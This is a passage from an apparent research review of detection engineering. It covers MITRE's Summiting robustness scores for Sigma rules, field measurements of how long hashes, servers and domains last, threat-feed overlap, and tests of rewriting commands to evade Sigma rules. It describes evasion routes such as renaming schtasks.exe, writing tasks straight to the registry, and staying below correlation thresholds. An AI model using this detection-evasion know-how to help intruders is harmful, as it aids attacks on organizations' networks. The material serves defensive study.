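- R(A OR B) = max(R(A), R(B))
- R(NOT A) = R(A)

If a rule requires both A and B, an attacker only has to avoid one of them, so the rule's level is that of the easier one to avoid. If either condition is enough to trigger the rule, the attacker has to avoid both, so the harder one sets the level. The exception is that two level 4 conditions joined by OR score 5 if together they cover every implementation of the technique.

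An exclusion is a NOT joined to the rest of the rule by AND, so by this arithmetic, an exclusion that an attacker can easily fit lowers the whole rule's score to its own. A note in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scheduled Task/Job* example says that exclusions don't affect the score and leaves the question to future research. But the Center's step-by-step guide, *How to Score Resistance to Adversary Evasion Over Time*, counts an exclusion in the score. Counting exclusions makes more sense, since an attacker who can make an attack fit one has evaded the rule.

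That guide scores a Sigma rule for named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to pass data to one another. The rule looks for pipe names found in settings files for Cobalt Strike. The Center put these names at level 1 because the attacker can change them without reworking the tool, and some imitate Windows' own names. They look like level 2 at first because the attacker brings the tool. The rule also has an exclusion, which lists names that belong to Windows processes and other installed software. The Center scored it at 3 because an attacker would need permissions and effort to alter those names. The rule's total is (1 AND 1) AND 3 = 1, and since the Center decided that a kernel component records the pipes, the rule scores 1K.

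The rule's developers had rated its severity as high. Severity measures how worrying a match is, so a rule can deserve a high severity rating and the lowest robustness rating.

### Finding what every implementation shares

To place a rule at level 5, an analyst must know what all implementations of the technique have in common. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps developed a method for finding this, called capability abstraction. The analyst takes several tools that do the same thing and traces which system functions each one calls, then what changes it makes on the computer. Tools that look unrelated often call the same functions or make the same changes.

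Different tools can carry out the same operation in different ways, though. SpecterOps' *Part 13: Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024), from a series on detection, refers to an earlier comparison of five tools for session enumeration, which means finding out who is logged in to which computer. The comparison overlaid the tools on one stack of function calls to show these differences. Testing a rule against a single test case is therefore not enough.

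MITRE's equivalent is the detection decomposition diagram, which Adams and colleagues introduced in version 2 in December 2024. It shows malicious and harmless ways of doing the same thing side by side, with the events each produces. Analysts use it to look for a spanning set, a group of traces chosen so that every way of carrying out the technique leaves at least one of them.

The table below applies this to scheduled tasks. It relies mainly on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Build a Robust Detection*.

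| How someone creates the task | schtasks.exe runs with /create | Event 4698 | Change to the task registry keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Scheduler window | No | Yes | Yes |
| PowerShell's Register-ScheduledTask command | No | Yes | Yes |
| schtasks.exe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of schtasks.exe with a new name | No | Yes | Yes |
| Writing directly to the registry | No | No | Yes |
| An administrator's or installer's ordinary work | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |

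The registry, Windows' database of settings, changes in every case, so the registry keys alone are a spanning set. But they also change in the last row, which shows legitimate activity. The guide notes that traces attackers can't easily avoid can be hard for ordinary users to avoid too.

The table accounts only for the implementations on the list used to build it. If someone finds a way to schedule a task without touching those keys, their rating drops to level 4.

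### Rewriting the scheduled-task rule

Version 1 of the method covered only robustness. Its users asked for fewer false alarms and a way to score network rules, and version 2 addressed both requests. Adams and colleagues build a rule in three steps: find the spanning sets, choose those most specific to malicious behavior, and add exclusions that attackers can't easily match. The scheduled-task example shows the trade-offs of each step.

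The original is a Sigma rule from 2019 that fires when a program whose file name ends in schtasks.exe runs with the option /create. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense put the option at level 3, since changing it would probably require the source code of schtasks.exe, which attackers don't have. But an attacker can copy the program and rename it, so the file name is at level 1. Because the two conditions are joined by AND, the rule takes the lower level and scores 1K.

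The rule also excludes events where the user name contains "AUTHORI" or "AUTORI", which covers Windows' own system accounts in several languages. An intruder who already runs programs as one of those accounts could evade the rule without renaming the file.

For the first rewrite, the Center created a task through the Task Scheduler window on a test machine running Sysmon, Microsoft's free tool for logging system activity. Sysmon recorded a new file in the folder where Windows keeps its tasks. A rule that matches any new file there scored 5U because the functions that trigger this event all run in user mode. A second rewrite, which matches changes to the registry keys, scored 5K. It covers edits and renames as well as new keys, so an attacker can't evade it by altering an existing entry.

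The Center gave up precision to get the higher score. It reports that the file rule produces many false positives and needs other conditions so that analysts don't ignore it. The registry rule fires on any new key under the same paths. Neither rule shows what the task will run, because the Sysmon events contain the task's name but not its command.

The missing command also makes the noise hard to remove. A defender could exclude approved task names, but an attacker can give a task any name, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense puts names at level 1. Under the Center's scoring method, a 5K rule with that exclusion would fall to level 1. An attacker could evade it by reusing the name of a common task, such as one that Microsoft Office creates.

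The guide uses event 4698 instead. This event records tasks created through the Task Scheduler window, PowerShell or schtasks.exe, but not tasks written directly to the registry, so it scores 4A. Unlike the Sysmon events, it contains the task's full definition, including the program the task will start. An attacker can't disguise that program without changing what the task does, so the Center puts the field at level 4. Adding an exclusion based on that field leaves the rule at 4A.

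The Center's example excludes a single Adobe task, whose folder an attacker can't modify without elevated permissions. Excluding an interpreter such as PowerShell would be much riskier, because a task definition stores the program and its arguments separately, and an exclusion that checked only the program would let any script through.

The guide tells defenders to assume that attackers know their rules, since many are public, and to keep only the exclusions secret. An attacker who knows this rule knows that it doesn't cover the direct route through the registry. ManageEngine, which sells SIEM software, covers that route with *Scheduled Task Created*, a registry rule in its library credited to the Summiting team. Without exclusions, that rule also produces an alert for every ordinary task.

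The guide reports no false-positive counts for any of these versions. It advises defenders to run the finished rule and see how many false positives it produces in an hour, day, week and month, because the number depends on the organization.

### Behavior that legitimate users also show

For some techniques, even a well-chosen log field won't distinguish an attacker from an employee. Intruders look up a computer's network settings to orient themselves, and support staff look them up every day. Version 3, from May 2025, deals with these cases. In *Ambiguous Techniques*, Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025) call a technique ambiguous if its observable traces aren't enough to determine intent, and describe three kinds of context that can help determine it.

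*Peripheral* context comes from outside the network, such as intelligence about who is attacking the organization's industry. It suits activity before a break-in, such as reconnaissance. *Chain-level* context comes from other techniques that occur before, during or after the one in question. *Technique-level* context comes from details of the event itself, including whose account it was, what command ran, when, and where in the network.

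Some of this context is easy to fake. A condition that looks for activity at odd hours is weak by the reasoning behind level 1, because attackers choose when they act, and an AI operator can be told to work only during office hours.

Feffer and colleagues also describe two ways of linking alerts. Direct correlation connects actions that depend on one another, such as a second step that works only if the first succeeded. It is meant for a known campaign, adversary or tool. Loose correlation counts suspicious signs on one computer or user, in any order, and suits a defender who has only a general idea of what the attacker will do. Feffer and colleagues found that strict sequences are often not worth the effort of implementing them.

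The Center's arithmetic extends to such counts. Suppose an attack would leave n signs and the rule fires when at least k appear. To evade the rule, the attacker has to suppress n − k + 1 signs and will choose the easiest, so the rule gets the level of the (n − k + 1)th easiest sign. With five signs at levels 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4 and a threshold of three, the attacker has to suppress three signs, and the rule scores 3. A rule requiring all five would score 1, the same as AND, while one that fires on any sign would score 4, the same as OR, but would raise far more false alarms.

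This is a reason to prefer loose correlation against an AI operator, which can easily change tools but still has to explore the network. However, the score is valid only if the defender has correctly guessed which signs the attack would leave. An attacker could also spread the exploration over several accounts and stay below the threshold on each one.

### Scoring by machine

The Center automated the scoring in its September 2026 release. Feffer describes a calculator that reads Sigma rules and computes their robustness, their precision, and how many known implementations of a technique they detect. To list the implementations, the Center used a language model to break down ATT&CK's entries and the tests in Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small scripts that reproduce attack techniques. A dictionary assigns fixed robustness and precision values to log sources and fields, so an analyst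 doesn't have to judge each one.

A route missing from both sources won't count as a gap, just as the Velociraptor route in *Synthetic APTs* was missing from the group profiles. A fixed value for precision is also questionable, because the Center's guide warns that results vary with each organization's policies and normal activity. For example, a new scheduled task may be rare on one company's servers but routine on another's.

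### How far to trust the scores

A Summiting score is an expert's judgment of how hard a rule would be to evade. The worked examples base the score on what an attacker would have to change, and they don't report attempts to evade the rewritten rules. Feffer explains how the calculator assigns scores but doesn't report testing whether high-scoring rules outlast low-scoring ones. Researchers could test this by scoring a set of rules, having attackers who don't know the scores rewrite the attacks, and checking whether the higher-scoring rules still fire more often.

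The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's own pages show that careful people can score the same thing differently. The scheduled-task example scores Sysmon's record of a new process as a kernel event, but the AdFind example scores it as user mode. The Center first classed the named-pipe event as user mode and moved it to kernel mode after more research, but the lookup table still lists it under user mode. That table also puts two of the three events in the 5K registry rule under user mode. The automatic dictionary should end such disagreements, though its scores could be consistent and still wrong.

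The evidence for an invariant can also be limited. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense called the task file invariant after describing one test, which created a task through the Task Scheduler window. The later guide singles out the two registry keys as spanning all implementations. If a task written directly to the registry leaves no file, the file rule belongs at level 4.

The most striking figure in the method's favor comes from a testimonial in Baker (2024), *Measure, maximize, and mature your threat-informed defense*, a set of conference slides. An unnamed user at a global consultancy reported scoring a client's rules and finding that "roughly 99.4%" were obsolete. Baker directs the Center, and the quotation doesn't give the client's name or the number of rules. The user cited three criteria: how brittle the rules were, whether they matched current threats, and how often someone updated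 them. A rule could fail on the last two and still be hard to evade, so the figure doesn't show how many rules were brittle. The user said the result shocked the client into action more than earlier penetration tests had, which is evidence that the scores persuade people.

AI operators may also narrow the gaps between levels 1 to 4. An attacker gets past a rule at these levels by renaming a file, editing a program, writing a replacement for a built-in tool, or finding another implementation, which are largely matters of programming and knowledge. The gap between levels 4 and 5 should shrink less, because level 5 relies on an invariant. Level 4 can still present obstacles that AI doesn't remove, though. For example, an attacker who wants to bypass event 4698 by writing directly to the registry must first get high privileges on that computer.

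## Field measurements: how long indicators and techniques last

If attackers can change hashes with almost no effort but find it hard to change their behavior, hashes should disappear from the record quickly and techniques should stay in use for years. But how long an indicator stays in use is only a rough measure of how hard it is to change. An attacker may keep a cheap domain name for months because nobody has blocked it, or lose an expensive server overnight because the hosting company shut it down.

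### File hashes

The best-known figure on hashes comes from Verizon's *2016 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on data from many organizations. Verizon measured the time between the first and last sighting of each malware hash. In one of its larger datasets, with 2.3 million hashes, 99 percent were seen for 58 seconds or less, and most appeared only once. Organizations would have gained little by sharing hashes, since only about 20,000 of almost 3.8 million distinct MD5 hashes, or half a percent, turned up at more than one organization. The previous year's edition had found that 70 to 90 percent of malware samples were unique to one organization. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a contributor to the report, highlighted that result in *2015 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR)*.

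The 58-second figure measures how rarely the contributors' sensors recorded the same file again, because a file recorded only once has a span of zero, however long the attacker kept using it. Verizon took the figure as a sign of how fast attackers modify their code, but the cause hardly matters to a defender if the hash doesn't reappear.

Some malware files are delivered many times. Unit 42 contributed records of 38 million network sessions that carried 2.7 million distinct malware samples, an average of about 14 sessions per sample. If most samples appeared only once or a few times, a small minority must have accounted for most of the traffic. A defender who got the hashes of that minority in time could have blocked many deliveries with a short list.

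More recently, Stairwell, a security company, took the 10,262 hashes that vendors had published in 769 threat reports between 2023 and mid-2025 and found another 16,104 variants of the malware. A defender who loaded every published hash would have missed more files than the list covered. Stairwell uses the result to promote its own approach to detection, and the count depends on how broadly it defines a variant.

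*Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) tests one of Bianco's placements more directly. He put fuzzy hashes, which tolerate small edits, four levels above ordinary hashes. In this study, ordinary hashes identified 16 to 18.5 percent of the malware files, and fuzzy hashes identified 17.9 to 20.7 percent. That gain of about two percentage points is hard to reconcile with a four-level gap. The tools attackers use to vary their files apparently make changes big enough to defeat both kinds of hash.

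### Addresses and control servers

Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) reports that Cobalt Strike control servers stay online for an average of 11.2 days and a median of 5.0, based on daily snapshots from the company's Internet-wide scans in April. The average is higher because a minority of servers last much longer than the rest. The snapshots cover only one month, so they miss part of the life of any server that was already running when April began or still running when it ended.

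A server that doesn't answer a scan may still be live. *BotScan* (2026) describes a 20-day search for the control servers of botnets built from hijacked devices such as cameras and routers. Among servers that answered at all, the median answered about one probe in ten. At that rate, if each probe is independent, a live server will stay silent through ten probes in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A scanner would need 29 silent probes in a row before the chance of missing a live server fell below 5 percent, and stopping sooner will make recorded lifetimes too short. Cobalt Strike servers may answer more reliably, but Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* (2025) found similar flickering in open directories, web folders that anyone can browse, which often vanish and reappear with their contents unchanged.

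Other addresses seem to last for years. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, USENIX Security 2019) studied threat feeds, the lists of indicators that companies and volunteers publish so that others can block them. Li and colleagues collected 47 feeds of IP addresses and 8 of file hashes every hour from December 2017 to July 2018, and compared the addresses with a 2016 collection. Three feeds that tracked malware servers shared more than 40 percent of their addresses with their own lists from two years earlier. Li and colleagues read this as a sign that a large share of old control servers were still a threat, but it may also reflect how the feeds' maintainers remove old entries. One of the three, the Feodo blacklist, kept more than 99 percent of its entries throughout the measurement period, while another, for the Zeus malware, dropped over 70 percent of its entries within six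 days.

Attackers also use some IP addresses that they never need to change. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) found two addresses that each served more than 230,000 malicious domains. Eight of the ten busiest addresses in its data belonged to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a large part of the web and so hides the servers behind it. Blocking one of those addresses would cut off legitimate sites too. The pyramid ranks an address by how hard it is for the attacker to replace, which is irrelevant when the defender can't reasonably block it.

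### Domain names

Mashood and Nabeel collected 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses with many security products. At least five products had flagged each domain. The researchers judged that attackers had registered 89 percent of them and hijacked the rest from legitimate owners. The median attacker-registered domain was 60 days old when it first appeared on VirusTotal. About 30 percent appeared within a week of registration, and 10 percent took more than 403 days.

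These are ages at first sighting, so they don't show how long the domains stayed in use afterwards. They may also be too low, because the researchers classed every domain at least three years old as hijacked. Half of these domains had existed for at least two months before the service recorded them. Attackers either left new names unused, which makes them look less suspicious, or used them unnoticed.

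*An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) measures the lifetimes of 5,854 domains from scam text messages that phone users had reported to 7726, a spam-reporting number. The median domain lasted 118 days, and 83 percent were still active after 10 days. The study attributes the long lifetimes partly to scammers re-registering the same names. It also cites earlier work that found an average of 59.4 days, so the result depends a lot on the sample.

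Kabra and colleagues estimated that an attacker can replace a domain in minutes, but the scammers kept theirs for months, which suggests that few defenders were forcing them to change. Domains are easy to replace partly because attackers buy them in bulk. In Mashood and Nabeel's data, 78 percent of the attackers' domains belonged to a batch of at least five registered through the same registrar on the same day, and the largest batch had 2,168. With so many domains, the biggest registrars would produce some batches of five by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a batch of 2,168.

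A domain can also stop working because a defender took it down. *INFERMAL* (2025) measures a domain's uptime from when a blocklist lists it until someone disables it. Its measurements start within minutes of the listing, because registrars and others typically deal with phishing sites within the first day. This uptime measures how quickly defenders act, not how hard it would have been for the attacker to change the domain. For some domains, the researchers also notified the registrar, to compare lifetimes with and without notification.

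The measured lifetimes increase in the same order as the levels of Bianco's pyramid. Most hashes appeared once, the median Cobalt Strike server lasted five days, and the median scam domain lasted almost four months. But the samples come from different years and different kinds of crime, and the comparison would look different for phishing sites that disappear within a day.

### How little the lists overlap

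Someone else's indicators help a defender only if the defender encounters the same ones. Li and colleagues found this unlikely, because most indicators appeared in only one feed. This was true of 73 percent of addresses in the feeds that listed addresses scanning the Internet for weaknesses. The share was 88 percent for addresses that guessed passwords, and over 97 percent for botnets, malware servers, exploits and spam. The hash feeds barely overlapped. More than 99.99 percent of the 944,257 hashes in the largest one appeared in no other feed.

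Li and colleagues used a network telescope to measure how much the scanning feeds missed. The telescope is a block of some 16 million mostly unused addresses, where almost any incoming traffic is suspicious. Over three months it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. All the feeds together listed fewer than 2 percent of them, and only around 10 percent of the scanners that probed more than 10,000 addresses in a day. The entries were more reliable, since 85 percent of the listed addresses also appeared in the telescope data, but some feeds included addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing.

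Companies pay for feeds partly because they expect better data. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial feeds, which the researchers could access because one of them was an intern at a customer. Such vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The researchers picked 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track and compared the indicators from 2013 to 2018. On average, the feeds had 2.5 percent of file hashes, 2.8 percent of IP addresses and 4.0 percent of domains in common. The researchers treated indicators as valid for 360 days, a generous choice that should have increased the overlap.

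Such a small overlap suggests that each vendor sees only a small part of what a group uses. Suppose two vendors each list 100 indicators for a group and 8 appear on both lists, an overlap of about 4 percent of the 192 distinct indicators. If each list were a random sample of everything the group used, the group would have used about 100 × 100 / 8 = 1,250 indicators, and each vendor would know 8 percent of them. But the lists aren't random samples. Two vendors with customers in different countries would have less overlap than random samples would, making the estimate too high. If both mostly catch the same careless operations, the estimate would be too low.

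*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites the low overlap to argue that enterprise feeds, which the study did not buy, would add limited coverage. Low overlap implies the opposite, because if two feeds share almost nothing, almost everything in the second is new. A stronger objection to these feeds is that a defender would need a great many of them.

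Recent studies of free sources find the same pattern. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that gathers indicators from social media. PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, lacked 95.4 percent of the 4,914 web addresses and domains checked against it, and in other comparisons the missing share was as high as 99.6 percent. However, of the 1,126 indicators that also appeared in six public feeds, the system found only 18.7 percent before the feeds did. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three blocklists of domains in June 2025. Two of them had 55,451 names in common, but only 665 names appeared in all three. BotScan's search found 112 live control servers that well-known feeds hadn't reported.

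Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used commercial feeds and found that most of them wanted to save their analysts' time. They liked small, selective lists because these caused fewer false alarms, and they rarely mentioned the attacks that such lists would miss.

### How late the lists are

An indicator that lasts five days is useful only if defenders receive it within that time. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tracked when 16 providers published addresses and domains that attackers used to exploit six critical software flaws from 2023.

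| Product with the flaw | Days from disclosure to first indicators | Indicators eventually published | Share in the first batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit Transfer | 30 | 149 | 44% |
| Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile | 12 | 23 | 78% |
| Barracuda Email Security Gateway | 8 | 31 | 38% |
| Axis License Plate Verifier | 3 | 16 | 68% |
| Metabase | 2 | 63 | 79% |
| PaperCut | 2 | 18 | 39% |

For MOVEit, the count more than doubled five days after the first batch, when providers found a new set of addresses. Six flaws are a small sample, and Kodituwakku and colleagues didn't measure when the indicators stopped being useful. They cite a survey in which 46 percent of respondents complained that providers failed to remove expired indicators.

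Attackers have become quicker since then. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88 percent of attacks in the first half of 2026 on flaws with published demonstration code took place within 48 hours of the flaw's disclosure, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*. If indicators still appeared at the 2023 pace, the first ones would arrive after most of those attacks.

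The commercial feeds were also slow. When both vendors studied by Bouwman and colleagues listed the same indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average, though that average comes from only 44 indicators. If a typical Cobalt Strike server lasts five days, an indicator that arrives a month later is mostly useful for searching old logs.

### Tools outlast their files

Cobalt Strike remains popular even though its servers last only days. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, ranks the malware families that people submit to its analysis service. Cobalt Strike, AsyncRAT, XWorm, Stealc and REMCOS RAT were in the top ten in the first half of 2025 and again a year later. AsyncRAT, a program for controlling a victim's computer remotely, had the most distinct hashes and control-server settings in 2026. Its users kept the tool but changed its hashes and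 server settings, which are lower on the pyramid.

This is the best field evidence here for the gap between the lower levels and tools, but it covers only one year, which included plenty of AI-written code. Recorded Future's ranking also places families higher when their users produce more copies, so it doesn't show which tools appear in the most intrusions. A tool can also change while keeping its family name, so a rule for last year's Cobalt Strike may not match this year's.

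### Intrusions without malware

Rules on hashes and tools work only if the intruder brings something to detect. CrowdStrike's figures suggest that this has become less common. Intrusions in which a person typed commands and used no malware made up 79 percent of its detections, up from 40 percent in 2019, according to *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025). Such an intruder may log in with a stolen password and then use Windows' own programs. There is then no malicious file to hash, and administrators run the same programs, so a behavior rule is often the only kind that can match.

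The share of malware-free detections could have risen without any decline in malware. Malware was involved in 60 of every 100 detections in 2019 and 21 of every 100 later. If the number of malware cases had held steady while other intrusions grew, total detections would have had to rise from 100 to about 286 to produce that drop. Better antivirus software could also lower malware's share by stopping files before they lead to anything an analyst would count.

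ThreatDown's *2026 State of Malware* (2026) quotes one of the company's analysts as saying they had not seen a malware infection case for five months, though that is only one person's caseload. The article in Virtualization Review puts the number of new malicious files at about 560,000 a day. Both can be true, because the analyst sees intrusions that got far enough to need investigating, while the daily figure counts files, most of which probably never got that far. Hash lists and antivirus software are still needed to stop those files, but they help little against the intrusions that succeed.

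Some of these attacks never touch the victim's files. Virtualization Review describes one called ConsentFix, in which the victim signs in on Microsoft's real login page. The browser then shows a web address containing an authorization code, which the attacker's page tricks the victim into handing over. With the code, the attacker can use a Microsoft application as the victim. Hardware security keys don't help, because the victim's login is genuine.

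### Counting techniques

ConsentFix also shows how a procedure can change while the technique keeps its name, so a count of techniques by label would miss the change. The first version asked the victim to copy the address and paste it into the attacker's page. A newer one has the victim drag and drop it. Training employees never to paste such an address would be less effective against the newer version, but a rule that looked for unfamiliar machines using the code would work as before.

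Broad categories of attack are stable almost by definition. In 2014, Verizon sorted incidents into nine patterns, including web application attacks, espionage and lost or stolen equipment, and found in 2016 that the same nine still fit. It also noted that espionage begins with actions, such as phishing, that many other kinds of attack share. This supports Bianco's idea that attackers reuse methods that work. But a pattern as broad as "web app attacks" would still fit if attackers changed their methods completely, so it gives a rule writer very little to rely on.

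More detailed counts depend heavily on who contributes. Phishing rose in Verizon's 2016 data partly because several contributors had information on the same campaign, which spread password-stealing malware called Dridex. Attackers got in within minutes in 82 percent of breaches, a share that the Dridex campaign also helped raise. Public agencies accounted for 47,237 of the 64,199 incidents that Verizon analyzed, because US agencies have to report even minor ones. Verizon also removed thousands of cases in which attackers had taken over a machine only to attack someone else. Including them would have swamped the other cases and changed the ranking.

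The annual rankings of ATT&CK techniques have the same weakness. A technique's position in any one of them depends as much on the source of the data as on what attackers do. Picus Security bases its ranking on malware files that it collects and analyzes, so it misses intrusions without malware, such as those in which an intruder uses only a stolen password to log in. Red Canary counts threats that it confirms on its own customers' systems. MITRE's Sightings project pools reports from organizations that choose to take part. A technique that stays near the top of all three rankings is probably common.

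All these counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed. CrowdStrike's hunting team narrows more than 14 million leads a day to about 36,000 customer notifications a year, according to Security Management. That is roughly one notification for every 140,000 leads. The company can count only the techniques that its filters and analysts pick out on its customers' computers. If attackers moved to a technique that the filters missed, the published figures would show the old techniques declining but not what replaced them. If attackers used the new technique alongside the old ones, the figures would look stable.

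The ATT&CK catalog also changes. Version 19 renamed the tactic Defense Evasion, which covered ways of avoiding detection, to Stealth, and split off part of it as a new tactic. Suppose a company recorded 1,000 cases of Defense Evasion in one year and saw the same attacks the next. If 300 of those cases now fall under the new tactic, its chart will show a 30 percent drop from Defense Evasion to Stealth. To compare the two years, an analyst must relabel the older cases under the new version, which is possible only if the company kept the details of each case as well as the totals.

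### What attackers change after exposure

The best way to test Bianco's ranking would be to follow one group from the day it learned what defenders knew about it. APT1 learned this when Mandiant's report exposed its domains and tools at once. If the pyramid is right, a group exposed this way should replace its domains first, then its tools, and change its working habits last or never.

Case histories of exposed groups, however, make attackers' habits look more durable than they are, because analysts recognize a group after its exposure by what it hasn't changed. If a group gets new servers but keeps its tools, analysts will report that it replaced its infrastructure. If it replaces everything, they will probably report that it went quiet, and may later announce a new group. The groups that changed their habits then drop out of the sample.

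Companies that rent servers to criminals are easier to follow because they have to register their networks. Recorded Future's (2026) review of malicious infrastructure in 2025 found that high-risk networks such as Virtualine Technologies kept operating despite sanctions and pressure from law enforcement by abusing the system that allocates Internet addresses and quickly changing their names. A company's name is equivalent to a domain name on the pyramid, and these companies changed it while continuing the same business. They are suppliers rather than intruders, though, and an intruder can't recover a lost technique by renaming it.

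The damage detection does to an attacker also depends on how many defenders learn of it. Bouwman and colleagues compared feeds from two vendors and found that when one identified a group's server, the other usually didn't list it. The group could therefore keep using the server against organizations that weren't the first vendor's customers. Bouwman and colleagues also quote Vincenzo Iozzo, then a senior director at CrowdStrike, as saying that if an attacker is detected on one machine, "all of your offensive infrastructure has to be scrapped". That would be true if every defender learned of the detection, but the comparison suggests that most don't.

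Behavior rules transfer better between defenders, because a defender can use a rule for detecting reads of LSASS memory without having encountered the group that does it. The low overlap between feeds is therefore an argument for behavior rules that doesn't depend on how hard it is for attackers to change their indicators. It would still hold if an AI operator set up new servers and compiled new tools for every victim, so that no two victims had hashes or addresses in common.

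## Controlled tests: rules against rewritten attacks

Field records show which traces attackers left, but not whether a rule would have caught the same attackers if they had worked differently. Researchers can test that directly by running an attack that the rule detects, finding another way to get the same effect, and checking whether the unchanged rule still fires.

### 292 rules, tested by hand

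Uetz, Herzog and colleagues knew of no earlier test of this kind on SIEM rules when they wrote *You Cannot Escape Me* (2023), which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. They tested the 292 rules in the public Sigma collection, as of 4 February 2021, that look for suspicious programs starting on Windows. These rules made up 41 percent of the collection. Each time a program starts, Windows or Sysmon can record a process-creation event containing the program's path, the full text of the command that started it, and the path of the program that launched it. Those three fields accounted for 84 percent of the search terms in the rules, and the command text alone for 45 percent.

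For each rule, the researchers ran the malicious command on a Windows 10 machine and checked that the rule matched. They then looked for another command that did exactly the same thing without matching. A variant didn't count if it triggered a Sigma rule that the original hadn't.

The researchers fully evaded 110 rules (38 percent) and partly evaded another 19 (7 percent). A partly evaded rule lists several alternatives, of which they got past at least one but not all. They suspected that 51 more rules could be evaded but couldn't confirm it, because they lacked the software involved, mostly malware, or because a conclusive answer would have taken too much work. Another 12 rules were broken and failed to detect what they were meant to detect. The team found no evasion for the remaining 100.

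The headline figure of 44 percent is the share of all 292 rules that were fully or partly evaded, which is 129 rules. Excluding the broken rules, the share is 46 percent, and it would be 64 percent if all 51 doubtful cases turned out to be evadable. The true share could be higher still, because failing to find an evasion doesn't prove that none exists.

All of the evasions were small changes to the text of the command. Uetz and colleagues point out that someone could make such a change by accident, by typing a command in a form the rule's author hadn't thought of. They also think it is practically impossible to repair the rules by adding patterns, because no fixed list can cover every way of writing a command.

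One of the evaded rules looks for schtasks.exe running with the option that creates a scheduled task. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense later used a rule with the same conditions as an example. Uetz and colleagues evaded the rule with a command that still ran the same program and created a task. So the Center's level 3 rating fits the option itself but is too high for a rule that searches for one way of writing it. The evasion wouldn't have affected a rule that detects the resulting registry change.

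### Catching the near misses

Uetz and colleagues also built AMIDES, a machine-learning classifier designed to run alongside the rules and catch commands that narrowly miss them. It learns from the search terms in an organization's own rules, which stand for malicious activity, and from ordinary commands recorded on the organization's network. AMIDES breaks each new command into words, gives rare words more weight, and classifies the command by which set it resembles more.

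This works because a rewritten command usually still looks a lot like the original. In a shorter article of the same name, three members of the team explain that the logs record a command at a point where most disguises must have been removed for the operating system to run it (Hackländer-Jansen, Herzog and Uetz, 2024).

The researchers tested AMIDES on recorded data from an organization with more than 50,000 users, covering about 155 million process-creation events over four weeks in May 2022. They trained AMIDES on the first two weeks, then tested it on the other two weeks mixed with their 512 evading commands. They had created those commands on separate test machines because running them on the organization's network would have been a security risk. AMIDES received only the command text, so it couldn't use the test machines' names to identify the evading commands.

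AMIDES flagged 358 of the 512 evading commands, or 70 percent, and raised no false alarms on 74.4 million harmless events. Those events covered two weeks, so the true average could still be up to about three false alarms in that time. For each command it flagged, AMIDES also listed the ten rules the attacker had most likely evaded, and the right rule was on the list 95 percent of the time. A version trained on recorded attacks instead of rules did no better, so an organization could train AMIDES on its existing rules without staging attacks.

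The false-alarm result may not carry over to other computers. All the recorded events came from machines running a remote-controlled web browser and related programs, such as PDF viewers, and only 266 different program names appeared in four weeks. Administrators' computers run a wider range of commands, including many that resemble attacks, so they would probably be harder to monitor without false alarms.

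With a more sensitive setting, AMIDES could catch about 26 more evasions, or 75 percent in all, but only about one alert in ten would be real. It would raise roughly 3,500 false alarms in two weeks, or 250 a day. A real network would see far fewer than 512 evasions in that time, so the share of alerts that are real would be much lower.

AMIDES compares text, so it can recognize only attacks that resemble the ones in the rules. Uetz and colleagues say it can't catch completely new types of attack, or code inserted into a harmless program that is already running. An attacker might also evade it by adding words that are common in harmless commands, though this would be hard to practice because AMIDES learns from each network's own activity. The team also tested AMIDES on three other kinds of record. It caught every evasion, but there were only three for each kind of record, and the harmless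 activity was simulated.

### Changing the program as well

A command that gets the same result through a different program may share hardly any text with the original. In *Catch Me If You Can*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, Shoaib, Muthusamy and colleagues introduced SPECTRA, which generates such commands automatically. They built it for red teams, which attack an organization with its permission to test its defenses. They tested it on Sigma's rules for process creation on Windows and compared it with an earlier method they call AMIDES. The AMIDES figures closely match Uetz and colleagues' results for their handmade variants, so the name here almost certainly refers to those variants and not the detector.

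The three main comparisons are percentages of different things:

| What the figure counts | Percentage of what | Earlier method | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules evaded | Rules tested | 37.6% | 72.9% |
| Variants that de-obfuscators, programs that undo disguises in a command, turned back | Evading commands generated | 78.1% | 4.5% |
| Variants that the evasion detector caught when set to raise no false alarms | Evading commands generated | 69.9% | 22.7% |

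The first row measures how many rules at least one variant evades. The other two rows measure how well the variants stay hidden from further checks. Of 292 rules, 72.9 percent would be 213, which is more than Uetz and colleagues would have found if all 51 of their doubtful cases had been evadable.

If SPECTRA generated the same number of variants for each evaded rule, multiplying the percentages gives the minimum share of rules that an attacker could get past while also avoiding the detector. It doesn't give the exact share because the percentages have different bases. The detector could then have caught every variant for at most 22.7 percent of the evaded rules. At least 77.3 percent of the evaded rules, or 56 percent of all the rules tested, would have a variant that neither the rule nor the detector caught. The same calculation for Uetz and colleagues' variants gives about 13 percent of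 all the rules tested, counting partly evaded rules.

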